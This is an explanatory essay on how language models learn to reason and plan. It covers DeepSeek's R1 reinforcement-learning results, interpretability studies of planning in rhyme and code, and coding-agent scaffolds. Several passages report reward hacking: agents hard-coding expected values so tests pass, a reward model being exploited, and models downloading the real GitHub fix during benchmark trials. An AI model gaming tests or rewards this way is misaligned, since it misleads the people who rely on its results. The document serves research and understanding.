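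R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew much longer. In one response, the model squared an equation twice, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started over.

Guo and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, which may have contributed to the later rise.

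Comparing long responses with many short ones gives stronger evidence than word count that the rechecking helped. On AIME 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 9.3% with one answer per problem and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64. The final R1 model got 79.8% with one long answer. The two models differ in other ways, but R1 could return to earlier steps in its response, whereas GPT-4o's 64 answers were independent and could not build on each other. R1 also used more reasoning tokens on harder problems. In a set of 2024 competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

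These results contradict the strong form of the decoding claim, because R1 often abandons a wrong approach later in the same response. However, Guo and colleagues note that it sometimes gets stuck in a faulty line of reasoning.

### Why tree search and step-level rewards failed

DeepSeek had tried two more structured approaches. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used. The model divided its answers into steps, and a second network, called a value model, estimated which partial answers were worth continuing. The team then trained both models on the solutions the search found.

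Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. Guo and colleagues limited how many continuations the search could explore from each step, but it then sometimes ended at a mediocre solution. The value model was also hard to train, and without a good one, the search could not keep improving the model that wrote the answers.

The other approach was to reward each reasoning step separately. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. Models judged steps unreliably, and people were too slow to label enough examples. Using a trained model to score steps also encourages reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns high scores by exploiting the scoring model's weaknesses. The team accepted that a scoring model can help choose among finished answers, but found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation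 during large-scale training.

They do not conclude that either approach is hopeless, but in their experiments, checking only the final answer worked better than trying to specify good intermediate steps.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

Reinforcement learning may only have made R1 do more often what its pretrained model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model cannot solve even in a few hundred attempts.

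They found the opposite in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

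A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck, especially in mathematics, where faulty reasoning can produce the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the original model's 25 problems, at least one response contained correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer in code, where a program must pass every test. Yue and colleagues also claimed that the original model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning, but their evidence for this was weaker because that analysis covered responses to just two problems.

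Guo and colleagues' view is partly compatible with this. They write that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning and that reinforcement learning unlocks it, but also that long chains of reasoning would have remained largely unexplored without reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position from Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum. Moving from easy problems to hard ones could plausibly help, because it gives the model some successes to learn from at each stage.

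Yue and colleagues studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of which had much less training than R1-Zero. One of their coding models trained for 832 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. They leave open whether more training would change the result and suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns could produce experience that the original model lacks.

On long tasks, making an existing ability more reliable can have much the same practical effect as adding a new one. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, with no chance to check between them. A model that can do every step, but gets each one right only half the time, completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task about 36% of the time. The loss of variety does hurt projects that depend on one unusual idea, because the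 trained model may no longer propose it.

The results also complicate the data claim. Yue and colleagues found that some of the original model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems were long and reflective, so it must have learned something about rechecking in pretraining. This doesn't prove that finished work was enough, because pretraining data can also include reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on many such traces, and that its training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

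Better evidence for the data claim comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Guo and colleagues used R1 to produce 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller models on them with ordinary next-token training and no reinforcement learning. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model got 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model solved more problems than its original model, even with many attempts. Next-token prediction can evidently teach a model to reason at length if the text includes the reasoning.

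### From single answers to whole repositories

Success in mathematics carried over only partly to software. The table compares DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, with the two reasoning models built from the same base. Aider-Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
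| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero nearly doubled V3's score in competition mathematics but barely improved on it at fixing bugs in real projects. Its low score on Aider-Polyglot may be partly because it follows instructions poorly. These figures give some support to Newman's expectation that developers would have to repeat the training for each new skill. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

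The method itself extends to software easily enough. A developer can turn an old bug fix into a training task like this:

1. Restore the project to its state before the fix, in an isolated environment where its tests can run.
2. Give the agent the bug report and hold back the tests that came with the fix.
3. Let the agent read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes or reaches a limit.
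4. Run the old tests and the held-back ones, and give a reward of 1 if they all pass.
5. Repeat this several times, and reinforce the rollouts that did better than the group average.

If $a_t$ is what the agent writes at turn $t$ and $o_t$ is what comes back from the environment, training adjusts

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

up or down according to the advantage of the whole rollout. The error messages and file contents are in the context, but the model gets no credit for predicting them. In the orders example, a rollout that opened a data file before writing the function would find the semicolons, while one that assumed commas would fail a test. Over many groups, training would make the agent more likely to open the file. Reinforcement learning on single answers cannot teach this, because the model has no file to open.

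The obstacle is the time each attempt takes. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million in total. If each attempt were a software rollout lasting an hour, 10,000 parallel environments would need about 22 days. If each lasted a day, they would need almost a year and a half. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, study agents that build machine-learning systems over 24 hours, and say that the cost of collecting and training on such long records makes this kind of training hard to scale. Their experiments nevertheless suggest that training models as coding agents can replace much of what scaffolds used to supply.

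Developers can reuse expensive rollouts by saving the successful ones and training on them as text, as Guo and colleagues proposed to do for software. This would provide the records of work that Newman described as missing, though the work would be done by agents. Producing these records on the scale of pretraining would be a large undertaking. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a tenth of that would require about 15 million rollouts if each were 100,000 tokens long.

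### What passing the tests leaves out

When the only reward comes at the end, every command in a successful rollout receives the same credit, whether it found the bug or wasted time. Chen and colleagues observe that such rewards become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers are responding by rewarding individual steps. Step rewards may suit software better than mathematics, because an agent can run the tests after each edit. But an agent can make more tests pass without making progress, by hard-coding an expected value or by patching a symptom in a way that makes the underlying fault harder to fix.

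The reward also depends on what the tests cover. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the bug fixes counted as successes on SWE-bench passed because of weak tests or leaked training data. If the tests used in training have similar gaps, reinforcement learning will make the faulty fixes more common. An evaluation that relies on the same assumptions may miss the problem.

Tests can fail to measure good design. Suppose eight agents build the billing system and all eight pass, but only one has chosen tables that can accommodate refunds. All eight have an advantage of zero, so training cannot favour the better design. If some agents fail for unrelated reasons, training will reinforce all the passing designs equally, whether good or bad. It may even favour the bad ones if they take less time to build.

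A second model could judge the code's quality, but that brings back the risk of reward hacking. When Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained with a reward model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. They used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

The task could also include later changes. After building the billing system, the agent would have to add refunds to its own code, and the reward would depend on both jobs. A good table layout would then increase the expected reward, but the reward would also depend on everything else the agent did. Suppose a better layout raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 95 rollouts with each layout, and each rollout would include both the original project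 and the later change.

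## Whether models plan internally before they write

Contrary to the lookahead claim, next-token prediction may teach a model to prepare for later text. One piece of evidence would be an internal plan for a later word that shapes the words before it. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such plans in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token.

### Three kinds of evidence

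Suppose a model is about to write the imports of the program that adds up orders. An experimenter could look for a plan to use `Decimal` in three ways:

1. Train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether `Decimal` will appear in the body.
2. Suppress the part of the activations that seems to represent `Decimal`, and check whether the body now uses floats.
3. Check whether the same change also removes the import.

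A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. The other two tests avoid this problem, because altering unused information would leave the output unchanged.

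Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or idea.

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and suppressing that representation may change the answer. This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, since a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

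### Early work on future tokens

Pal, Sun and colleagues provided evidence of the first kind in *Future Lens* (2023). They took the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at a single token and inserted them into an unrelated prompt. For example, the activations at "in" from "Madison Square Garden is located in" might lead the model to write "New York City" there. With a prompt optimised for the purpose, the method recovered the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the preceding token. They tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier.

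*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes things it doesn't need yet because they will help later. In the second, called the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

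Ordinary training does encourage pre-caching. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the network's parameters as used at position $i$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j>i$ adjust the computation at one token to reduce errors at later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without these terms and measured how much worse they performed.

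They first used an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to apply a function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results. Computing the function for each number as it arrived was much easier, even though the result might never be needed. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the normal model's scaled loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. A model that always answered zero would have a loss of 1.26.

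The gap on ordinary language was small for GPT-2, which suggests that the model relied mostly on breadcrumbs. The gap was no longer negligible for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Next-token training can therefore teach a network to prepare information for later use, but this experiment did not test whether the network chooses its earlier words to fit a later one.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

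In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported evidence of all three kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers wanted to know whether the model chose "rabbit" before starting the line or only when it reached the end. Individual units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit", then altered those features in the original model to test the explanation.

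The important features were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the experimenters suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also suppress both candidates and make the model end on "green", a word unrelated to the carrot. This only worked when they intervened at the line break.

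The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model replace the comparison with a construction that suited "habit". This is the third kind of evidence, because the representation of a later word influenced the words leading up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. That figure is based only on the last word, and the rest of the line fits that word better in some of their examples than in others. After a line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the whole line leads up to the word. In a verse about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" doesn't fit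 the rest of the line.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. The tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. The paper also says that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases are successes. Its rhyming couplet example is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

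### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used similar methods to look for a simpler kind of planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested five versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an", the model has to anticipate a noun that begins with a vowel. This resembles choosing the `Decimal` import, except that the reason for the choice comes in the next word.

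All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest also wrote "a" when "an" was correct. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did progressively better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Inability to work out the later word doesn't fully explain why the smaller models failed. In a similar test about how many dogs were left, models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

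The experimenters found features for planned words such as "accountant" at the last token before the article, and intervened in two ways:

- On examples the model got right, they set the features to zero. This made "an" less likely where it was correct.
- On examples the model got wrong, they raised the features to five times their usual strength. This made "an" much more likely where it was correct, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

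Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and the model can default to it. Amplifying random features did not improve performance.

The "accountant" features might have raised the probability of "an" directly, as a simple word association. To check, Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed while changing the planning features. The effects became much weaker, so the plan must work largely through intermediate features that promote one article or the other. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models showed similar planning.

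These results show how next-token prediction can teach a model to plan. When the training text contains "an accountant", a model that anticipates "accountant" has a lower loss on "an", the very next token, so no special objective is necessary.

During training, teacher forcing supplies the right article even if the model fails to predict "an". Hanna and Ameisen, citing Bachmann and Nagarajan's work on the star graph, suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan. They think reinforcement learning may increase that pressure, but they did not test this.

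### How far ahead models plan in couplets

Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning when models had to complete couplets. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without much planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the first line to retrieve the rhyme sound.

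To test whether the rhyme influenced the rest of the line, the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, and the words before it changed too. Next, the researchers removed the last word and had the models fill it in, still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models were no more likely to produce that rhyme after the altered words than after the original ones, so steering had changed the middle of the line without making it lead up to the new ending.

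Hanna and Ameisen did find some shorter plans. In a few couplets, features for "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features while the model wrote children's stories sometimes led it to write a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". These features were rare, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom plans several tokens ahead.

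Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They calculated the average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another. For a change from "-ing" to "-ight", the resulting steering vector is

$$s=1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{ight}}-\bar h_{\text{ing}}\big)$$

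where $\bar h$ is an average activation. They added this vector to the activations at a single token. After a first line that ended in "wing", one of the models normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took a completed second line, removed its last word and discarded the first line. The model had to finish fragments such as "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that they came from a poem. If the remaining words led up to the original rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often than chance. All 23 models did. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The researchers conclude that models as small as 1 billion parameters plan implicitly, though more weakly than larger ones.

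The disagreement may come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed every influence except the line itself, so their test can detect a weaker effect, or a plan that covers only the last few words. In the one model whose internals Maar and colleagues studied closely, the rhyme usually affected word choice near the end of the line, which is compatible with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found.

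### Where models keep the rhyme

Haiku stored its planned rhyme at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether Qwen-3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 also do this. They first trained probes on about 1,000 couplets to predict the final word from activations at different points.

In the larger models of all three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, probes predicting a token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The line break was apparently where the models collected information for the rhyme.

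The next experiment tested whether the models used this information. It used two versions of a prompt, one with a first line ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". The experimenters ran the "fright" version but replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" version, then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the line ended "someone would appear".

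The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when the experimenters replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. Replacing the activations there in its most effective layer redirected 63% of the rhymes. The other models contained the information at the line break but did not use it, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses what the probe detects. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depended on the activations at the rhyme word in the early layers and on those at the line break from around layer 30. Five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, accounted for most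 of the transfer from the rhyme word to the line break.

These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. A larger check with steering vectors gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2 9B, an older model that Ma and Rui did not test.

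The other models could still have been preparing for the rhyme. They don't have to copy it to the line break, because they can get the sound from "fright" whenever they need it. Similarly, a poet writing to the same rhyme could choose "night" before starting the second line, or keep looking back at the first line and settle on a word near the end.

A model that looks back at the rhyme word can also adjust the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues steered every model at the rhyme word, and this changed the words before the ending even in models where steering at the line break had little effect. The near-zero results in the table therefore reflect where a model stores the rhyme, and don't show that the rhyme has no influence until the end of the line.

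The high figures for the rhyme word don't prove foresight either. In the early layers, replacing the activations at "fright" with those at "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that chose its final word at the last moment would also switch rhymes.

### Plans in short programs

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested for planning in code using 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B could solve. They counted a feature as planning only if it represented a later token and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed something in between, and removed the later token from the output.

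One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by the second item. The model's solution used Python's `sorted` function with the argument `key=lambda x: x[1]`, in which the 1 refers to the second item. Just before writing the comma that precedes this argument, the model already had features for the 1, eight tokens away. Suppressing those features made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

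The method identified planning in 13 of the 60 exercises and improvisation in 11. The other 36 were inconclusive, sometimes because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppressing the features produced nonsense. The 13 cases show that planning occurs in code, but they don't establish how common it is. When Nainani and colleagues gave the same model the couplet about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of planning the rhyme.

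Of the 24 classified exercises, the base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 that the tuned model had improvised but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model had planned. The base model also had plans, but they were sometimes wrong. For one formula, it had features for both the correct token and an incorrect one, and suppressing the features for the incorrect token led it to the right answer. Training after pretraining may therefore help a model choose between plans that it can already form.

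Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied multi-step problems using small models they had trained to find paths through a network. They compressed the models' activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much the codes from the prompt revealed about the models' later choices.

For short paths, with two intermediate nodes, the codes contained more information about the second node than the first. The models may have been working backwards from the goal. In text generated from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. How far a model looks ahead seems to depend on what the task requires.

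Each network also had two correct paths and one decoy. When a next-token model solved a short problem, its activations before answering contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not choose as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. The models may have been computing both solutions, but this evidence is correlational because the experimenters did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

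### From a line of verse to a program

The experiments refute the strongest form of the lookahead claim, that next-token prediction teaches no planning. A model's representation of "accountant" can make it write "an" first, and its representation of a later digit can make it write a comma. Both effects appear in models with well under 100 billion parameters.

Most of these plans, however, concern one word, sound or digit, and the longest reach to the end of a line. No single later token represents the table layout of a billing system, so researchers can't look for a plan of that kind the way they looked for "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing a model's more general decisions, such as why it made a particular suggestion, but say little work has done this.

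These results are also hard to extrapolate to the models that now run coding agents. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest open one has 70 billion parameters. Planning became more common with size in Qwen-3, which suggests larger models may plan further ahead. But Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B did, so size alone doesn't determine how a model prepares.

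A more relevant test would give a coding model a long specification that mentions refunds only at the end, then ask it to write the table definitions first. Researchers could suppress the model's representation of refunds while it writes the tables and check whether the tables still support refunds. If they didn't, that would be evidence that the model designs the tables with refunds in mind. If they did, the model might have another representation of refunds, or it might have copied a common design that happens to support them. Researchers would also have to stop the model from writing out its reasoning first, because a written plan could guide the design without any internal one.

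## Agent scaffolds from Auto-GPT to 2026

An agent that is adding refunds to a billing system can write its plan to a file, which the scaffold stores, and read it again an hour later. It doesn't have to hold the whole plan in its activations.

### One feature request through the loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to add partial refunds to its billing system, which has several hundred files. The run might go like this:

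1. The model requests a text search for "payment". The scaffold runs the search and appends the results, and the model opens the table definitions and the code that charges cards.
2. The model writes a plan: store refunds, add a function that issues them, update the reports, add tests.
3. It edits the code so that a refund is a payment with a negative amount.
4. It runs the tests. One fails because the monthly revenue report rejects negative payments.
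5. It reads the report's code, finds two other reports with the same rule, and moves refunds to a table of their own.
6. It runs the tests again, and they pass. The model records its progress in a file.
7. The context window is almost full, so the scaffold starts a new session with an empty context. The model reads the original request and the progress file, then carries on.

The progress file might look like this:

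```text
Done:     refunds table, refund function, monthly report
Decided:  separate table, because three reports reject negative payments
To do:    tax export still assumes one payment per invoice
```

The model only has to produce the next action in each call, and it sees the failed test in time to change the design. The next session starts fresh, so the model knows why the table is separate only because it wrote down the reason. Without that line, it might go back to negative payments in an attempt to simplify the design.

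### What each part supplies

Tools let the model look things up and change work it has already done. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. All eleven find code through text search, file-name patterns and similar methods.

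A plan file keeps the remaining steps in view. The scaffold that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* stores the plan outside the conversation and appends the current version to the model's input on every turn, so compressing the history can't remove the plan.

Summarising the context makes room for further work. In the most complete version of the same scaffold, when the history fills 60% of the usable window, the scaffold replaces old, bulky tool outputs with short stubs. If the history still exceeds 85% of the window, the model summarises the oldest part. The original request and the latest turns stay word for word.

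In some scaffolds, a separate reviewer checks the work in its own session, without seeing the worker's reasoning. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested one such scaffold, LongHorizon-Harness, which divides a task among a manager, an executor and an auditor. If all the roles run on the same model, they may still miss the same problems.

Parallel agents can try several designs at once or divide up the work, but somebody then has to choose between the results or merge them.

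When a model ends a run before the work is complete, the simplest rule is to prompt it to continue whenever it stops. Scaffolds also need a rule for stopping a model that keeps repeating the same actions without progress. Fan and colleagues' scaffold issues a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing ones.

### From ReAct to Agentless

Barbaste and colleagues credit ReAct, a method from 2022, with the cycle that most agents still use. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning, requests an action and reads the result. Each result can reveal a false assumption that a chain of thought without tools might carry through to the answer.

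Auto-GPT, released in 2023, let GPT-4 set its own subtasks. Newman thought GPT-4's training text had not prepared it for such work, and a later experiment with a weak model makes this plausible. Fan and colleagues gave the smallest of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models a command line and removed the usual tools for reading, searching and editing files. On a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after it called tools that the scaffold did not offer. The model was repeating tool calls from its training instead of translating them into commands.

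Auto-GPT was probably also limited by a short context window. In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens. In Fan and colleagues' smallest setting, models had 32,000 tokens and still overflowed the window on 79% of bug-fixing tasks when the scaffold didn't shorten the history. Those models and tasks differ from Auto-GPT's, but the results suggest that a loop achieves little if the model can't use the tools or runs out of context.

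SWE-agent, from 2024, introduced what its developers called an agent-computer interface, a set of tools for viewing and editing files designed for language models. A command that prints a whole file wastes space in a small context window, and a model that has to retype a file to change one line may introduce new mistakes. The same project later produced mini-SWE-agent, which dropped these tools and went back to the command line.

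Agentless, also from 2024, replaced the loop with three fixed stages: locating the fault, writing a repair and validating it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it was competitive with agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug fixes. For such tasks, a programmer could set the order of the steps in advance, and letting the model choose its next action added little. The refund request is harder to fit into fixed stages because the failing report changed the design halfway through.

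By 2026, commercial coding agents had features for longer tasks. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex keeps memory across sessions, and that Claude Code can start other agents, which can start their own.

### Whole scaffolds compared

If these parts matter, the same model should do better in some scaffolds than in others. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much the scores varied by chance. They cut off internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials.

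The hardest set consisted of the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take a person more than an hour. Each of the three scaffolds scored highest with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied on the remaining model. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds' scores were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, the same as repeating a run in the same scaffold, while changing the model altered 26%.

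On a set of 445 bug fixes, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

Some individual pairings did show an effect. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 34 of those trials, a length limit cut off the model's response and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of those trials failed. On the hard tasks with one of the DeepSeek models, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. A developer who tested only one model could therefore rank OpenCode either above or below mini-SWE-agent, depending on the model.

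A single run can also mislead. In one DeepSeek model's first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs, no difference was significant. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant gain in score with the model held fixed, though token use nearly doubled.

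*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. It similarly found small differences in success, with rates for the same model 0 to 8 points apart, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The 40-fold gap probably reflects different ways of counting. With one of the models, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, and OpenCode's is about 26,000. An agent normally sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every turn, and 750 tokens would hardly cover the instructions. Vats and Golev took a single total from Goose, but added up input, output and cached tokens for the other two scaffolds. Those two totals differed only 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other.

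Liu and Han's cost figures are more reliable because they applied one price list per model to input, cached input and output. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another. With that model, the extra spending brought no detectable gain in solved tasks.

### Changing one part at a time

Two scaffolds can score the same even if some of their parts help and others hurt. Fan and colleagues therefore kept the loop fixed and varied planning, tools and context management separately. They tested Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

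Managing the context helped most when the context window was small. With a 32,000-token window, it raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by 35.7 points. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points, because most runs fitted in the window without it. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

The methods of shortening the history had similar success rates, and using stubs before summaries was cheapest on average. One version stored the removed outputs and gave the model a tool to retrieve them. In more than half of the settings with this tool, no model used it, and the tool did not improve accuracy.

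For planning and tools, Fan and colleagues used the 128,000-token window. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. "Shell only" means that the model kept its plan but lost the special tools for files, searching and the web:

| Model | SWE-bench, plan and all tools | SWE-bench, no plan | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, plan and all tools | Terminal-Bench, no plan | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
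|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 39.3 | 43.8 |

Keeping a plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success on SWE-bench. Without a plan, 69% of that model's runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 28% with one. The two strongest models did no better with a plan, but it cut their costs on SWE-bench by about 30%. The steps they skipped were mostly checks after an edit. Skipping them did little harm on short bug fixes, but it could be riskier in a large project where one change can break distant code.

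This experiment removed the plan file and the instructions to keep one. The models could still plan in their reasoning, so the result doesn't show that strong models can work without planning.

The largest Nemotron did better on SWE-bench with only the command line than with all the tools, at less than half the cost. Mistral did slightly better than Nemotron when both had all the tools, but lost 23 points with only the command line. A third of its command-line runs ended without an edit, compared with 1% when it had all the tools. Removing the tools also removed some automatic checks, such as a scan for errors after each edit to a Python file, so the two setups differed in more than the number of tools. General ability alone does not determine which interface suits a model, and the tools it learned to use in training probably matter too.

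### Search trees and teams of agents

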